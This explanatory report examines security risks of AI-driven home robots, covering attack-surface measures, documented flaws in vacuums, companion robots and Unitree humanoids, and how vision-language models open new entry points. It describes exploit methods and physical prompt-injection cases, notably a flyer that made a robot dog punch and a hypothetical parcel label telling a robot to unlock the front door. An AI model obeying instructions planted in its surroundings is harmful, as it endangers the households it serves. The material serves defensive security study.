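# Security and safety risks of general-purpose AI with physical access to private homes

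## General-purpose AI in the home and the meaning of attack surface

General-purpose AI is software that can attempt many kinds of task from ordinary instructions, including tasks its makers didn't specifically build it for. Chatbots, the most familiar example, deal mostly in text, pictures and sound, so a bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it. Companies are now putting the same kind of software into home robots. A home robot is any machine that senses and moves in a home, from a robot vacuum to a humanoid with hands. The newest ones take spoken requests, see through cameras and pick things up. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe a single machine that might cook a meal, fold the laundry and look after a sick relative.

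A machine with these abilities can also do a good deal of harm, and researchers disagree about where most of the added danger lies. Some point to the weak passwords and neglected software that have long been common in cheap connected devices. Others worry about the AI model itself, which strangers may be able to steer with words or pictures. Roboticists often worry more about plain mistakes, such as leaving a pan on the heat. Some of the people best placed to abuse a home robot are its authorized users.

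### What is in homes in December 2026

Most of the AI in private homes cannot handle physical objects. Amazon and Google began moving their household voice assistants onto large language models in 2025, under the names Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue and answer text. These assistants listen, talk and switch other devices on and off.

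Mobile robots are common too, but nearly all of them clean floors or mow lawns. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put sales of consumer robots at close to 20 million in 2024, with domestic chores by far the largest group. IFR bases that figure on a sample of suppliers and does not scale it up to the whole industry.

The humanoid that has come closest to ordinary buyers is NEO, from the Californian company 1X. 1X opened orders in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries to homes in 2026 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). It counted 10,000 reservations in five days. On 30 April 2026, 1X wrote in *NEO Factory* that the robots then leaving its production line were going first to its own staff, for development and for testing in homes. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported the same order of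 events. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", though some employees had taken home rejected NEO heads and were using them to control their televisions and other devices. 1X does not appear to have announced a delivery to a paying customer by the start of December, though a quiet first shipment might not have made the news.

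Its nearest rival for the home is Figure 03, from the company Figure. That robot runs on Helix, a vision-language-action model, which is an AI model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. The makers' own figures for the two machines look like this:

| | 1X NEO | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000, or $499 a month | None given at launch |
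| Weight | 30 kg | 9% less than Figure 02; no figure in kilograms at launch |
| Payload | Carries 25 kg, lifts 68 kg | None given at launch |
| Connections | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, 5G | Wireless data upload at 10 gigabits per second |
| Senses | Two fisheye cameras, directional microphones | Main cameras, a camera in each palm, fingertip sensors, microphone |

The monthly price comes with a six-month commitment, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). The payload figures need some care, because *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists 8 kg for each arm, much less than 25 kg. Still, 25 kg is more than most four-year-olds weigh, and a large pot of boiling water can weigh 8 kg. The review also lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and a battery life of about four hours.

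*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, in a trial across 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure's robots finished 56% of attempts at household tasks. Figure counted an attempt only if the robot completed the whole task. A comparison model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour finished 9%. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) adds that the Figure robots' rates ranged from 40% for tidying toys to 67% for making beds. It also describes Gatsby, a San Francisco firm that has sold apartment cleaning by humanoid robot for $150 per clean since May 2026, so a household can have a humanoid in its home without owning one.

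Worldwide shipment figures are far larger, but they are a poor measure of how many robots are in homes. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment and performance or to research and the collection of training data, about 19% to service and guidance work in places like shops, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most 3%, or roughly 660 machines, for every other use, and Counterpoint lists no category for homes. The entertainment figure may include a few private buyers, since small humanoids sell well in that category.

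Other counts differ. TechNode (2026) gave about 19,100 for the same six months and put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's split unless "commercial" includes robots hired for shows. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reported a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported later Counterpoint figures, which added over 16,000 for the third quarter and brought the year's total above 38,000. None of these figures is a count of humanoids in family homes. That number is probably small in December 2026, and employees and test households account for much of it.

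### An example home

In a hypothetical house, a parent lives with a four-year-old child. A voice assistant sits on the kitchen counter. The front door has a smart lock that opens with a keypad code, a phone app or a request to the assistant. The old stove has knobs and no network connection. A cleaner comes every Tuesday and lets herself in with her own code.

Then the parent buys a humanoid about the size and strength of NEO. It joins the home Wi-Fi, and the parent links it to the assistant and the lock so that it can let guests in. It has its own app, remembers past conversations, and can move freely through every room on the ground floor.

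### What "attack surface" means

A system's *attack surface* is all the points through which an attacker can send something into it or get something out. The idea comes from software. In 2003 Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, compared versions of Windows by counting and weighting the types of feature that attackers had exploited before, such as open network connections and services that started by default. A version with fewer of these features switched on had a smaller attack surface, whether or not anyone had yet found a flaw in it.

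Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, later turned the count into a formal measure. They looked at three kinds of resource. *Entry and exit points* are the parts of a program that take data in or send data out. *Channels* are the connections that an attacker uses to reach those points, such as a network port. *Untrusted data items* are things like files that an attacker can write and the program will later read, or the other way round. Each resource gets a ratio, the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of getting to use it, and the measure adds the ratios up separately for each kind:

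attack surface = ( Σ damage ÷ effort for points, Σ damage ÷ effort for channels, Σ damage ÷ effort for data )

For a piece of code, they used the privileges it runs with to estimate the damage an attack could do, and the access rights an attacker needs before calling it to estimate the effort. Code therefore scores high if it runs with full control of the computer and anyone can call it, and low if it has few privileges and only an administrator can call it.

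So an attack surface can grow in two ways. A new device may add points of entry, or it may increase the damage an attacker can do through an existing point that takes the same effort to reach. Suppose the parent in the example home uses one password for everything. Before the humanoid arrives, a thief who steals the password can play music and unlock the door. Afterwards, the thief can also see through the humanoid's cameras and use its hands. The password takes the same effort to steal as before, so the ratio of damage to effort has risen.

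The measure has limits, and they matter more in a house than on a server. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, and a product with a large surface may have no flaws. It also needs a scale for damage. Privilege levels on a computer can be roughly ranked, but there is no agreed way to compare the harm from a leaked video of a child in the bath with the harm from a hot pan on the floor. For homes, it is safer to use the ratio as a guide to thinking about risk than to rely on a total.

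Some robotics researchers use the term more narrowly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can directly undermine the trustworthiness of something the robot relies on, and sorts published attacks into twelve such surfaces. This definition is useful for tracing a single attack back to where it began. The older, broader definition suits a whole house better because it also covers data leaking out.

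### From an instruction to a movement and back

To see where those points lie on a robot, it helps to follow one chore through the machine. Liu and colleagues write a single pass like this:

(*u*, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ) → *s*ₜ → *h*ₜ → *p*ₜ → *a*ₜ → *r*ₜ₊₁ → *x*ₜ₊₁

The humanoid takes three inputs. The first is the task *u*, here the parent's request to clear the table. The second is its memory *m*ₜ, which holds earlier conversations and anything it has looked up, for example that the child's cup is kept on the low shelf. The third is the raw observation *o*ₜ from its cameras and other sensors.

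The software uses these inputs to build *s*ₜ, a description of the room that includes a cup near the edge of the table, two plates, and a child on the floor. The model reasons over that description (*h*ₜ) and produces a plan *p*ₜ, perhaps to pick up the cup first and then the plates. The plan becomes *a*ₜ, a command the motors can carry out, such as moving the right hand forward and closing the fingers. The robot's state changes to *r*ₜ₊₁, with the arm out and the cup in its grip, and the room changes to *x*ₜ₊₁, with no cup on the table. Then the cameras take a new picture and the cycle repeats.

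A robot differs from a chatbot with a camera because its actions change what it sees next. If its hand closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips a cup, the next image no longer matches the plan. Liu and colleagues note that small errors can build up this way over a long task. However, a robot that looks again after acting also has a chance to detect its own error.

Language models and vision-language-action models cover different parts of the chain. A language model is good at the early part, working out what the parent meant and breaking the job into steps. Other software can then turn those steps into motion. A vision-language-action model may go straight from picture and sentence to movement, so the description, the reasoning and the plan may never exist in readable form. Some robots add a *world model*, which predicts how the room will change over the next several actions, so that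 the robot can choose actions by their likely results.

Sinha and colleagues point out that many robot models are too large to run fully on the robot and depend on computers in a data centre (the cloud). The robot sends camera images out of the house and receives commands back, and anyone who gets into that connection can watch the images or alter the commands. 1X has instead fitted a powerful Nvidia computer in each NEO robot, so that perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions can run on board "without heavy cloud computing". That removes one exposed link, but the robot still has an app and three kinds of radio, and its maker can still access it remotely.

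The maker needs that reach for software updates. An update comes from outside the loop and can change every step in it, including how the robot interprets a picture and how hard it may grip. 1X advertises that NEO's abilities will grow with each update. Owners will want these improvements, and security fixes even more. But the same channel serves the whole *fleet*, meaning all the robots that share one maker's software, accounts and cloud servers, so a bad update could reach thousands of homes on the same night.

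Each arrow in the chain is a possible *trust boundary*, a point where information passes into a part of the system that has more authority to act. For example, if a shopping list on the fridge appears in a camera image and the model lets the words on it shape a plan, those words can affect what the robot does with its hands. An attacker would more often have had to break into the motor controls of a conventional robot to get the same influence.

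### The ways in, before and after the humanoid

In the example home the list of entry and exit points changes like this:

| | Before | What the humanoid adds |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Wi-Fi router, the lock's and assistant's radios | Its own Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G |
| Accounts | The apps for the lock and the assistant | An app that can set chores and schedule them |
| Sound | Anyone within earshot of the kitchen counter | Anyone within earshot of the robot, in any room it enters |
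| Sight | Nothing | Every sign, screen, label and object in view |
| Memory | The assistant's saved conversations | The robot's record of conversations and routines |
| Software | Updates for the lock and the assistant | Updates for the robot, and the data its model learned from |
| People elsewhere | The device makers' support staff | Remote operators who can guide the robot through a chore |
| What can leak out | Voice recordings, times the door opened | Moving pictures from every room |
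| What a command can reach | The door | The stove, the drawers, the medicine shelf, the child |

The 5G radio is easy to overlook. Its mobile connection bypasses the home router, so even a router that a parent has configured well cannot filter that traffic.

The last row changes most. The stove had no attack surface in the computing sense, because only someone standing in the kitchen could turn its knobs. Now a robot that takes instructions over a network can turn them too. A household that refused to buy a connected stove, perhaps because of this risk, has ended up with something close to one. The same applies to the kitchen knives and the bolt on the back door, which the robot can also reach.

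The arrangement with the lock and the assistant also creates routes between devices. A stranger who gets into the assistant's account may be able to pass a request to the robot, and a stranger who controls the robot can open the door even if the lock itself is secure. How practical these attacks are depends on the product. A robot that ignores the assistant unless the parent confirms on a phone closes one of these routes but is somewhat less convenient.

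### Compromise, misuse and failure

Entry points are only part of the risk, because a robot can do harm without anyone getting in. Suppose the parent comes home to find a plastic bowl melting on a lit burner. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

A stranger may have stolen the password to the robot's app and told it to turn on the stove. This is *compromise*, which occurs when someone with no right to a system gains control of it or access to its data. Or the cleaner, whom the parent allows to give the robot chores, may have acted out of spite and told it to light the burner. This is *misuse*, the harmful use of a working system by someone who is allowed to use it. Or the parent may have asked for soup, and the robot warmed it in a pan, then set the child's plastic bowl on the burner it had left on. This is *failure*, unintended harm caused by a system's own mistake or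 fault.

The bowl looks the same each time, but the remedies have little in common. A stronger password would have kept out the stranger but not the cleaner, and removing the cleaner's permissions would not have taught the robot to keep plastic off the stove. Sinha and colleagues count leaving plastic on a stove among the hazards that a robot can avoid only by understanding what objects are and what they are for. A robot that moves smoothly and avoids collisions can still make this mistake.

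Real cases will not always fit into one category. If a stranger hides an instruction in a picture that the robot's cameras pick up, and the robot obeys, this is compromise, because someone with no right to the robot has controlled it, even without stealing a password. The case of a four-year-old who asks the robot to fetch the matches is harder to classify. The child may well have permission to ask it for things and certainly means no harm. If the robot brings the matches, this could be called misuse by the child or failure by the robot. Failure seems more accurate, because a robot sold for family homes will have children talking to it every day.

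## The view that home robots are insecure for ordinary reasons

Many security researchers see little new in how a stranger would get into a home robot. They think it has the same faults as doorbell cameras, baby monitors and other everyday objects with an internet connection, known as the internet of things (IoT). In February 2026, news spread of a man who could look through the cameras of thousands of other people's robot vacuums. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, gave it one line of comment in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026): "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that."

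This view is fairly hopeful. If the faults are old, makers can fix them with known methods, without first solving any open problem in AI. The evidence for the view is the record of published flaws. Nearly all of that record comes from researchers who tested machines they owned, since few criminal attacks on home robots are publicly known apart from the 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs vacuums.

### Servers that don't check who owns the robot

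When the parent in the example home taps "start" in the robot's app, the app usually sends the command to the maker's server, which forwards it to the robot. Before forwarding it, the server should verify who sent the command (*authentication*) and check whether that person is allowed to control this particular robot (*authorization*). If it skips the second check, any customer may be able to control every other customer's robot.

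The February case resulted from an ordinary failure to check who owned which vacuum. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum exchanged messages with DJI's servers, and he extracted his own *token*, data that proves a user's identity to a server. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and generate floor plans of strangers' homes without guessing anyone's password. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that he watched a journalist's vacuum clean the journalist's living room. DJI then sent out patches that installed automatically, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum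 Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026).

A flaw in Shark robot vacuums let someone who extracted the digital certificate from one machine send commands to others in the same Amazon cloud region, and get live video, stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords from them. The certificate is a file that identifies a vacuum to the Amazon cloud service used by its maker, SharkNinja. Each vacuum had its own, but SharkNinja had not restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that the researcher who found the flaw, under the name tokay0, tested it only on vacuums he had bought. He also monitored one region for 24 hours and counted about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of those machines gave a reply suggesting that they had the vulnerable feature.

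Tokay0 saw the 674,000 vacuums online but did not break into them. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

SharkNinja fixed the problem on its own servers on 20 July 2026, so owners had nothing to install, but the company was slow to act. Tokay0 had reported the flaw on 1 March. SharkNinja acknowledged it eleven days later, then promised a repair by 10 July and missed that date. The repair seems to have come on the day he published.

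*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security firm Finite State, who called the case a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". By his account, the cloud service identified each vacuum correctly but gave it too much access. Weak protection inside the vacuum let tokay0 extract the certificate, and careless handling of cloud messages let him run commands on other machines. Each weakness might have looked minor to a team that tested only its own part of the product.

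Another case involving Azdoufal emerged in October 2026, concerning Eiliko, a talking companion robot made by Energize Lab. He could read 13 million conversations (about 190 per robot) from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots, according to an investigation by The Verge summarized in TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The records included more than 31,000 profiles of children, and the service had also written personality descriptions of its users. One described a woman who "currently feels isolated", a detail that could help a scammer target her.

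A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko robot and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the transcript within minutes. He then altered the robot's stored memory and the way its language model responded. It began calling the reporter Martha, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and in a later test gave sexually explicit orders. Some safeguards still worked. For example, the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once.

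The exact server fault is less clear here than in the other two cases. But Energize Lab had left some photographs of children and short recordings at web addresses that anyone could open, so a basic access check was clearly missing. A proponent of the ordinary-security view can fairly argue that the language model was irrelevant, because a secure server would not have given Azdoufal access to the robot's memory.

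### Wireless setup that accepts strangers

A new home robot needs the Wi-Fi password to get online. The owner's phone usually sends it over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, so the robot has to accept commands from a phone it has never connected to before. Unless the maker adds a safeguard, such as requiring the owner to press a button on the robot or enter a code printed inside the box, the robot has no way to distinguish the owner's phone from one in the street.

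The best-documented failures of this kind are in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market. Many of its buyers so far are laboratories and universities, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, told Campbell that every household may have a small robot in ten years.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first flaw, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected two of Unitree's four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that Unitree had protected the setup link with encryption keys fixed in the software, and those keys had become public. A stranger in Bluetooth range could therefore pass as an authorized user. The robot's software also failed to check the Wi-Fi details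 it received, so the stranger could insert commands that ran with *root* access, meaning full control of the computer. To IEEE Spectrum's knowledge, UniPwn was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

*UniBLEed*, by Olivier Laflamme, another independent researcher, followed in August 2026. Laflamme found two routes to root access on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists separately from the standard G1. One ran through the robot's chatbot service and needed access to its local network. The other began over Bluetooth, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how it worked. The robot accepted the first setup messages from any nearby device. Later steps required a secret key that only Unitree's cloud could unlock, but the cloud would unlock it for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they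 owned the robot. An attacker could then use a memory error in the setup software to take full control of the computer that moves the robot.

The Bluetooth flaw depended on the same missing check as the flaw in the vacuums. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes it as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity 7.7 out of 10. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that memory errors of this type are decades older than humanoid robots.

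Both sets of findings came with a warning that an infected robot could infect others nearby. Laflamme tested this on two G1s in one room. His test is good evidence that one robot can pass the attack to another, but weak evidence of how far an outbreak would spread through a building where some robots are off, out of range or running newer software. Few homes have two humanoids, though an infection could spread between homes in an apartment block with a robot on every floor.

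Unitree handled the two reports differently. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre after about two months, and it announced that it had finished most of the fixes only after they went public. In 2026 it added the missing ownership check to its cloud within about two months and paid Laflamme a bounty, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new firmware (the software built into a device) came out on 1 September and is said to block the whole attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

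That is real progress in a year, but new flaws keep turning up. In late October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks. Like UniPwn, it involves *command injection*, in which software runs text from outside as if it were a system command.

Some professional robots also have weak security, including the Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. Modern Robotics describes an INCIBE advisory on three serious flaws in the robot's control software. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in, watch through the cameras and steer the robot. Another flaw let an attacker disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory lists no fix.

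### Data that goes to the maker

A home robot can send data to people the household never meant to share it with, even if no one hacks it. In September 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, published *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a detailed examination of one Unitree G1. He took the robot apart, copied its file system and monitored its network traffic. He reported that it kept lasting connections to outside servers and sent them information about its state without notifying the user or asking for explicit consent.

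The contents of that information are less certain. Mayoral-Vilches lists audio, visual and spatial data as well as motor readings. IEEE Spectrum wrote more cautiously that the transmissions could "potentially include" sound, images and spatial data. Ammon News reported the interval in its headline, *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Battery levels and joint temperatures would be ordinary maintenance data, but pictures of a child's bedroom would not. The connection alone doesn't show which of these a particular household's robot is sending.

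Some of the G1's security was carefully designed. Mayoral-Vilches found two layers of encryption around its configuration files and an orderly system for managing its internal services. However, some of the encryption used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them without access to the robot. He describes the machine as a mixture of sophisticated defences and critical weaknesses, which seems fairer than calling it wholly insecure.

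Stored data adds to the attack surface, so it belongs in a discussion of security even though some people would treat it only as a privacy problem. Azdoufal was able to search millions of conversations only because Energize Lab had kept them. Shuttleworth advises makers not to keep or send sensitive information that the device doesn't need. The maker of a humanoid that films every room has a commercial reason not to follow this advice, because doing so would leave it less video to train its next model on.

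### How common the flaws are

Individual cases can mislead, since a few spectacular ones may come from a few bad products. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics gives these figures from its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

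| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reach the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134, including drones and AI software | 79.1% |
| An attacker needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255, robots only | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255, robots only | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255, robots only | 31.8% |

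Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. That fits the ordinary-security view well, because security engineers are used to dealing with network connections and logins. The group stresses that the last row is its own judgment, not a count of proven attacks.

The figures count published flaws, not robots in use, so they don't mean that two thirds of home robots are open to anyone online. They also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A short list of flaws for a more expensive humanoid could therefore mean that few outsiders have been able to buy one. Counts also vary with what a database includes. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier collection that included weaknesses as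 well as confirmed vulnerabilities, and Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 flaws in robotic systems by 2020, about four times the 255 robot records in the new database.

The low rate of confirmed fixes for robots is the most worrying figure. Some makers fix flaws without announcing it, so a flaw with no confirmed fix may already be closed. But the same analysis found confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws in AI software. Part of the gap probably comes from how updates reach people. A developer can replace a software library in minutes, while a robot's owner may have to install new firmware, if the maker still produces any. According to Vacuum Wars, owners of two Eufy vacuums had to check the version numbers themselves in 2026 after a US government warning.

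Companies that gain when buyers worry about security helped produce some of this evidence. VicOne, a security firm, helped build the database, and CTFtime, a website for hacking contests, lists the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory as organizers of the related Robotic Hacking Village. Alias Robotics also sells robot security. However, DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree all changed their systems in response to the reports, so the main cases don't depend on the claims of security vendors.

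### The same mistakes nine years apart

IOActive, a security consultancy, has examined robots twice. In 2017 it assessed more than a dozen robots from companies including SoftBank and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws. The flaws included network services that required no login, unencrypted communications and updates that the robots did not verify.

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports follow-up tests, done with Alias Robotics, on three consumer machines: a Hookii robot lawnmower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which is worn to help with walking. This time an AI agent did most of the analysis, starting with only each product's name and access to the machine. People guided it and stepped in when tests reached the makers' servers. The agent found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical. None of the three machines had the basic protections IOActive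 recommended in 2017.

Every lawnmower came with the same login details. Starting from one mower, the agent reached the maker's message server, found 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could command any of them. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without a login. The window cleaner installed any update it received without checking where it came from.

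The average number of flaws found per robot was about four in 2017 and nearly thirteen in 2026, but these figures are not directly comparable. IOActive examined different kinds of product with a different tool in 2017, and the AI agent used in 2026 may have found more of the flaws that were there. The kinds of flaw are a better comparison, and they had barely changed. Makers' responses to security researchers had barely changed either. In 2017 four of six companies replied to IOActive, and two of them promised fixes that never came. In 2026 Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions."

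IOActive argues that robots used to have some accidental protection because few attackers understood them, and that AI has now removed it. Azdoufal's use of a coding assistant on his vacuum supports this argument. The claim is probably too strong in general, since Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, but products as open as the window cleaner seem to have little of this protection left. The flaws are old, which strengthens the ordinary-security view. However, a maker can no longer count on years of obscurity before someone finds them, which complicates that view.

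### What the known repairs would have stopped

Security engineers have standard remedies for most of these flaws. Matching them to the cases gives a fairer test of the view than a general promise of "better security":

| Remedy | Would have stopped or limited | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership check on every command | DJI, Shark, the cloud step in UniBLEed, probably Energize Lab | UniPwn, which needed no server |
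| Separate key for each device | The lawnmower fleet, much of UniPwn's reach | Shark, which already had separate certificates |
| Signed updates | False updates on the window cleaner and exoskeleton | DJI, Shark, Energize Lab |
| Flaw reporting | No flaw by itself, but long delays like Shark's | Makers who ignore reports |
| Separate home network | Attacks from the robot on laptops and other devices | DJI, Shark, Energize Lab, Bluetooth attacks |

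An ownership check is the most useful of these. The server refuses a command unless its records link the sender to the robot named in the command. It has to check every command and every request for data, because an attacker can use one unchecked route, such as the one that gave out G1 keys, to bypass the other checks. A maker can add the check for its whole fleet at once, without new hardware.

Giving each robot its own key limits the damage when an attacker takes one apart, because one mower's login details won't work on another. The maker still has to restrict what each key can do, as the Shark case showed. Separate keys also would not have fixed UniPwn's second fault, which required Unitree to stop its software from running Wi-Fi details as commands.

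With signed updates, the maker uses a secret key to attach a code to each software update, and the robot installs only updates whose code matches. The window cleaner had no such check. The exoskeleton's update files had only a checksum, a short number that detects accidental damage but that anyone can recalculate for a forged file. Signatures don't protect against flaws in the genuine software.

A good process for reporting flaws includes a public contact address for researchers, a quick reply and a deadline. Alias Robotics gives makers 90 days before it publishes. SharkNinja took more than four months, despite a written policy that promised regular updates, so a policy only works if someone in the company has the authority to act on it. Bounties may also help. DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

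A separate home network is the only remedy on the list that a household can apply itself. Many routers offer a guest network, and the parent could use it to keep the robot away from the family's laptops. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI hacking agent on the G1 to map Unitree's cloud servers, so an attacker can use a robot as a base for attacking other computers, which makes the separation worth doing. He also advises Unitree owners to switch off Bluetooth. But the DJI and Shark flaws worked through the makers' own servers, over the same internet connection the vacuums needed for normal use, so a guest network would not have protected the video. In the example home, it also would not affect the 5G radio, and if the robot reaches the front-door lock through the two makers' clouds, separating the two devices at the router won't break that link.

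None of these remedies would have stopped the G1 from sending data to Unitree, because that traffic was part of the design. Preventing it would require Unitree to collect less data and ask permission first.

The ordinary-security view explains the known break-ins well, since one or two inexpensive changes would have prevented most of them or limited them to a single robot. It doesn't explain as well why companies that could make those changes so often don't. Buyers can see how neatly a robot folds a towel but not whether its server checks ownership, so paying for better security does little for a maker's sales. Legal duties may change that. Until then, families may still be living with robots whose flaws engineers know how to fix.

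### A robot that does what its makers built it to do

This view does not account for attacks that work through what a robot sees. In June 2026 iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* described a demonstration by VicOne at a security conference in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had used a vision-language-action model to train a robot dog to strike a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. They then held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer's ordinary text included some words about combat in large bold type, and the dog threw a punch after the model processed the new camera image.

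VicOne trained this robot itself and chose the flyer, so the demonstration is weak evidence about how easily a stranger could mislead a product on sale. But the attack only required the robot to see a paper flyer. No one stole a token, joined a network or installed false software, so a server's ownership check and a software signature check would both have passed.

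## The view that the AI model opens new ways in

Researchers who see the AI model as the main new danger expect many attacks on home robots to work like VicOne's flyer. A robot that runs on a general-purpose model takes in requests, signs, emails and its own saved notes, and any of these can affect what its hands do next. Liu and colleagues write that content that was once only information "can acquire physical authority".

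Ordinary software keeps commands apart from data. A calendar program displays a meeting's title and does nothing else with it, whatever the title says. Programmers sometimes get this separation wrong, as Unitree did when its robots ran Wi-Fi details as system commands, but they know how to fix it. A language model has no such separation. The maker's rules, the parent's request and the words on a cereal box all reach it as parts of one input, and only its training determines which parts it acts on. Better training makes it act on the wrong parts less often but does not rule this out.

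The maker can't simply stop the robot from reading, either, because the parent will want it to follow a recipe, check a medicine label and notice the cleaner's wet-floor sign. The owner wrote none of these words, but all of them should affect what the robot does. The hard part is letting the wet-floor sign change the robot's route without letting some other sign change who may come into the house.

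This is the main disagreement with the ordinary-security view. If the model is itself a way in, a stranger might still be able to steer the robot with a well-placed sentence even after the maker has made all the standard repairs.

### Where an attack begins

Researchers usually name attacks on AI by technique, which can hide where the trouble starts. A malicious instruction, for example, might arrive in the owner's own request, on a screen in the room, in a document or from another robot. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 58 published attacks and 61 defences up to 15 August 2026, sort them by the *first compromised trust boundary*. They count each attack at the point where it enters, however far its effects travel, and group their twelve surfaces into five layers:

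| Layer | Surface | What the attacker changes first | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model and training data | Examples or files that go into the model before sale | 16 |
| Incoming information | Owner's instructions | The spoken or typed request | 15 |
| | Context and memory | Saved conversations, documents, results from other software | 2 |
| | Meaningful things in the room | Signs, screens and labels that the camera reads correctly | 10 |
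| | Cameras and other sensors | The raw picture or sound | 29 |
| | World state | The robot's record of where things are | 4 |
| Reasoning and decisions | Internal reasoning | The steps between seeing and planning | 12 |
| | Plans and goals | The list of things to do | 17 |
| | Action commands | The code or movement commands | 29 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Network and cloud services | Messages between the robot's parts, or to the cloud | 6 |
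| | Other robots | Messages from another machine | 4 |
| Physical execution | Motor control and availability | The motion itself, or the ability to move at all | 5 |

The last column adds up to more than 58 because one attack can involve several surfaces.

Liu and colleagues then describe each attack with four items:

𝒜 = ⟨*B*₀, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩

*B*₀ is the first compromised boundary, *M* the mechanism (how the attacker does it), *P* the path through other parts of the robot, and *E* the final effect.

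Suppose a stranger leaves a parcel at the front door of the example home. A large printed label on it poses as a notice from the robot's maker and says the door must stay unlocked for a collection. The humanoid carries the parcel inside, and its camera reads the label perfectly. If the robot then unlocks the door, the four items are:

- *B*₀: the meaningful things in the room, because the label is the first thing the attacker controls
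- *M*: physical prompt injection, meaning an instruction planted in the robot's surroundings
- *P*: the robot's plan, which now includes the lock, and then the command it sends to the lock
- *E*: an unlocked front door

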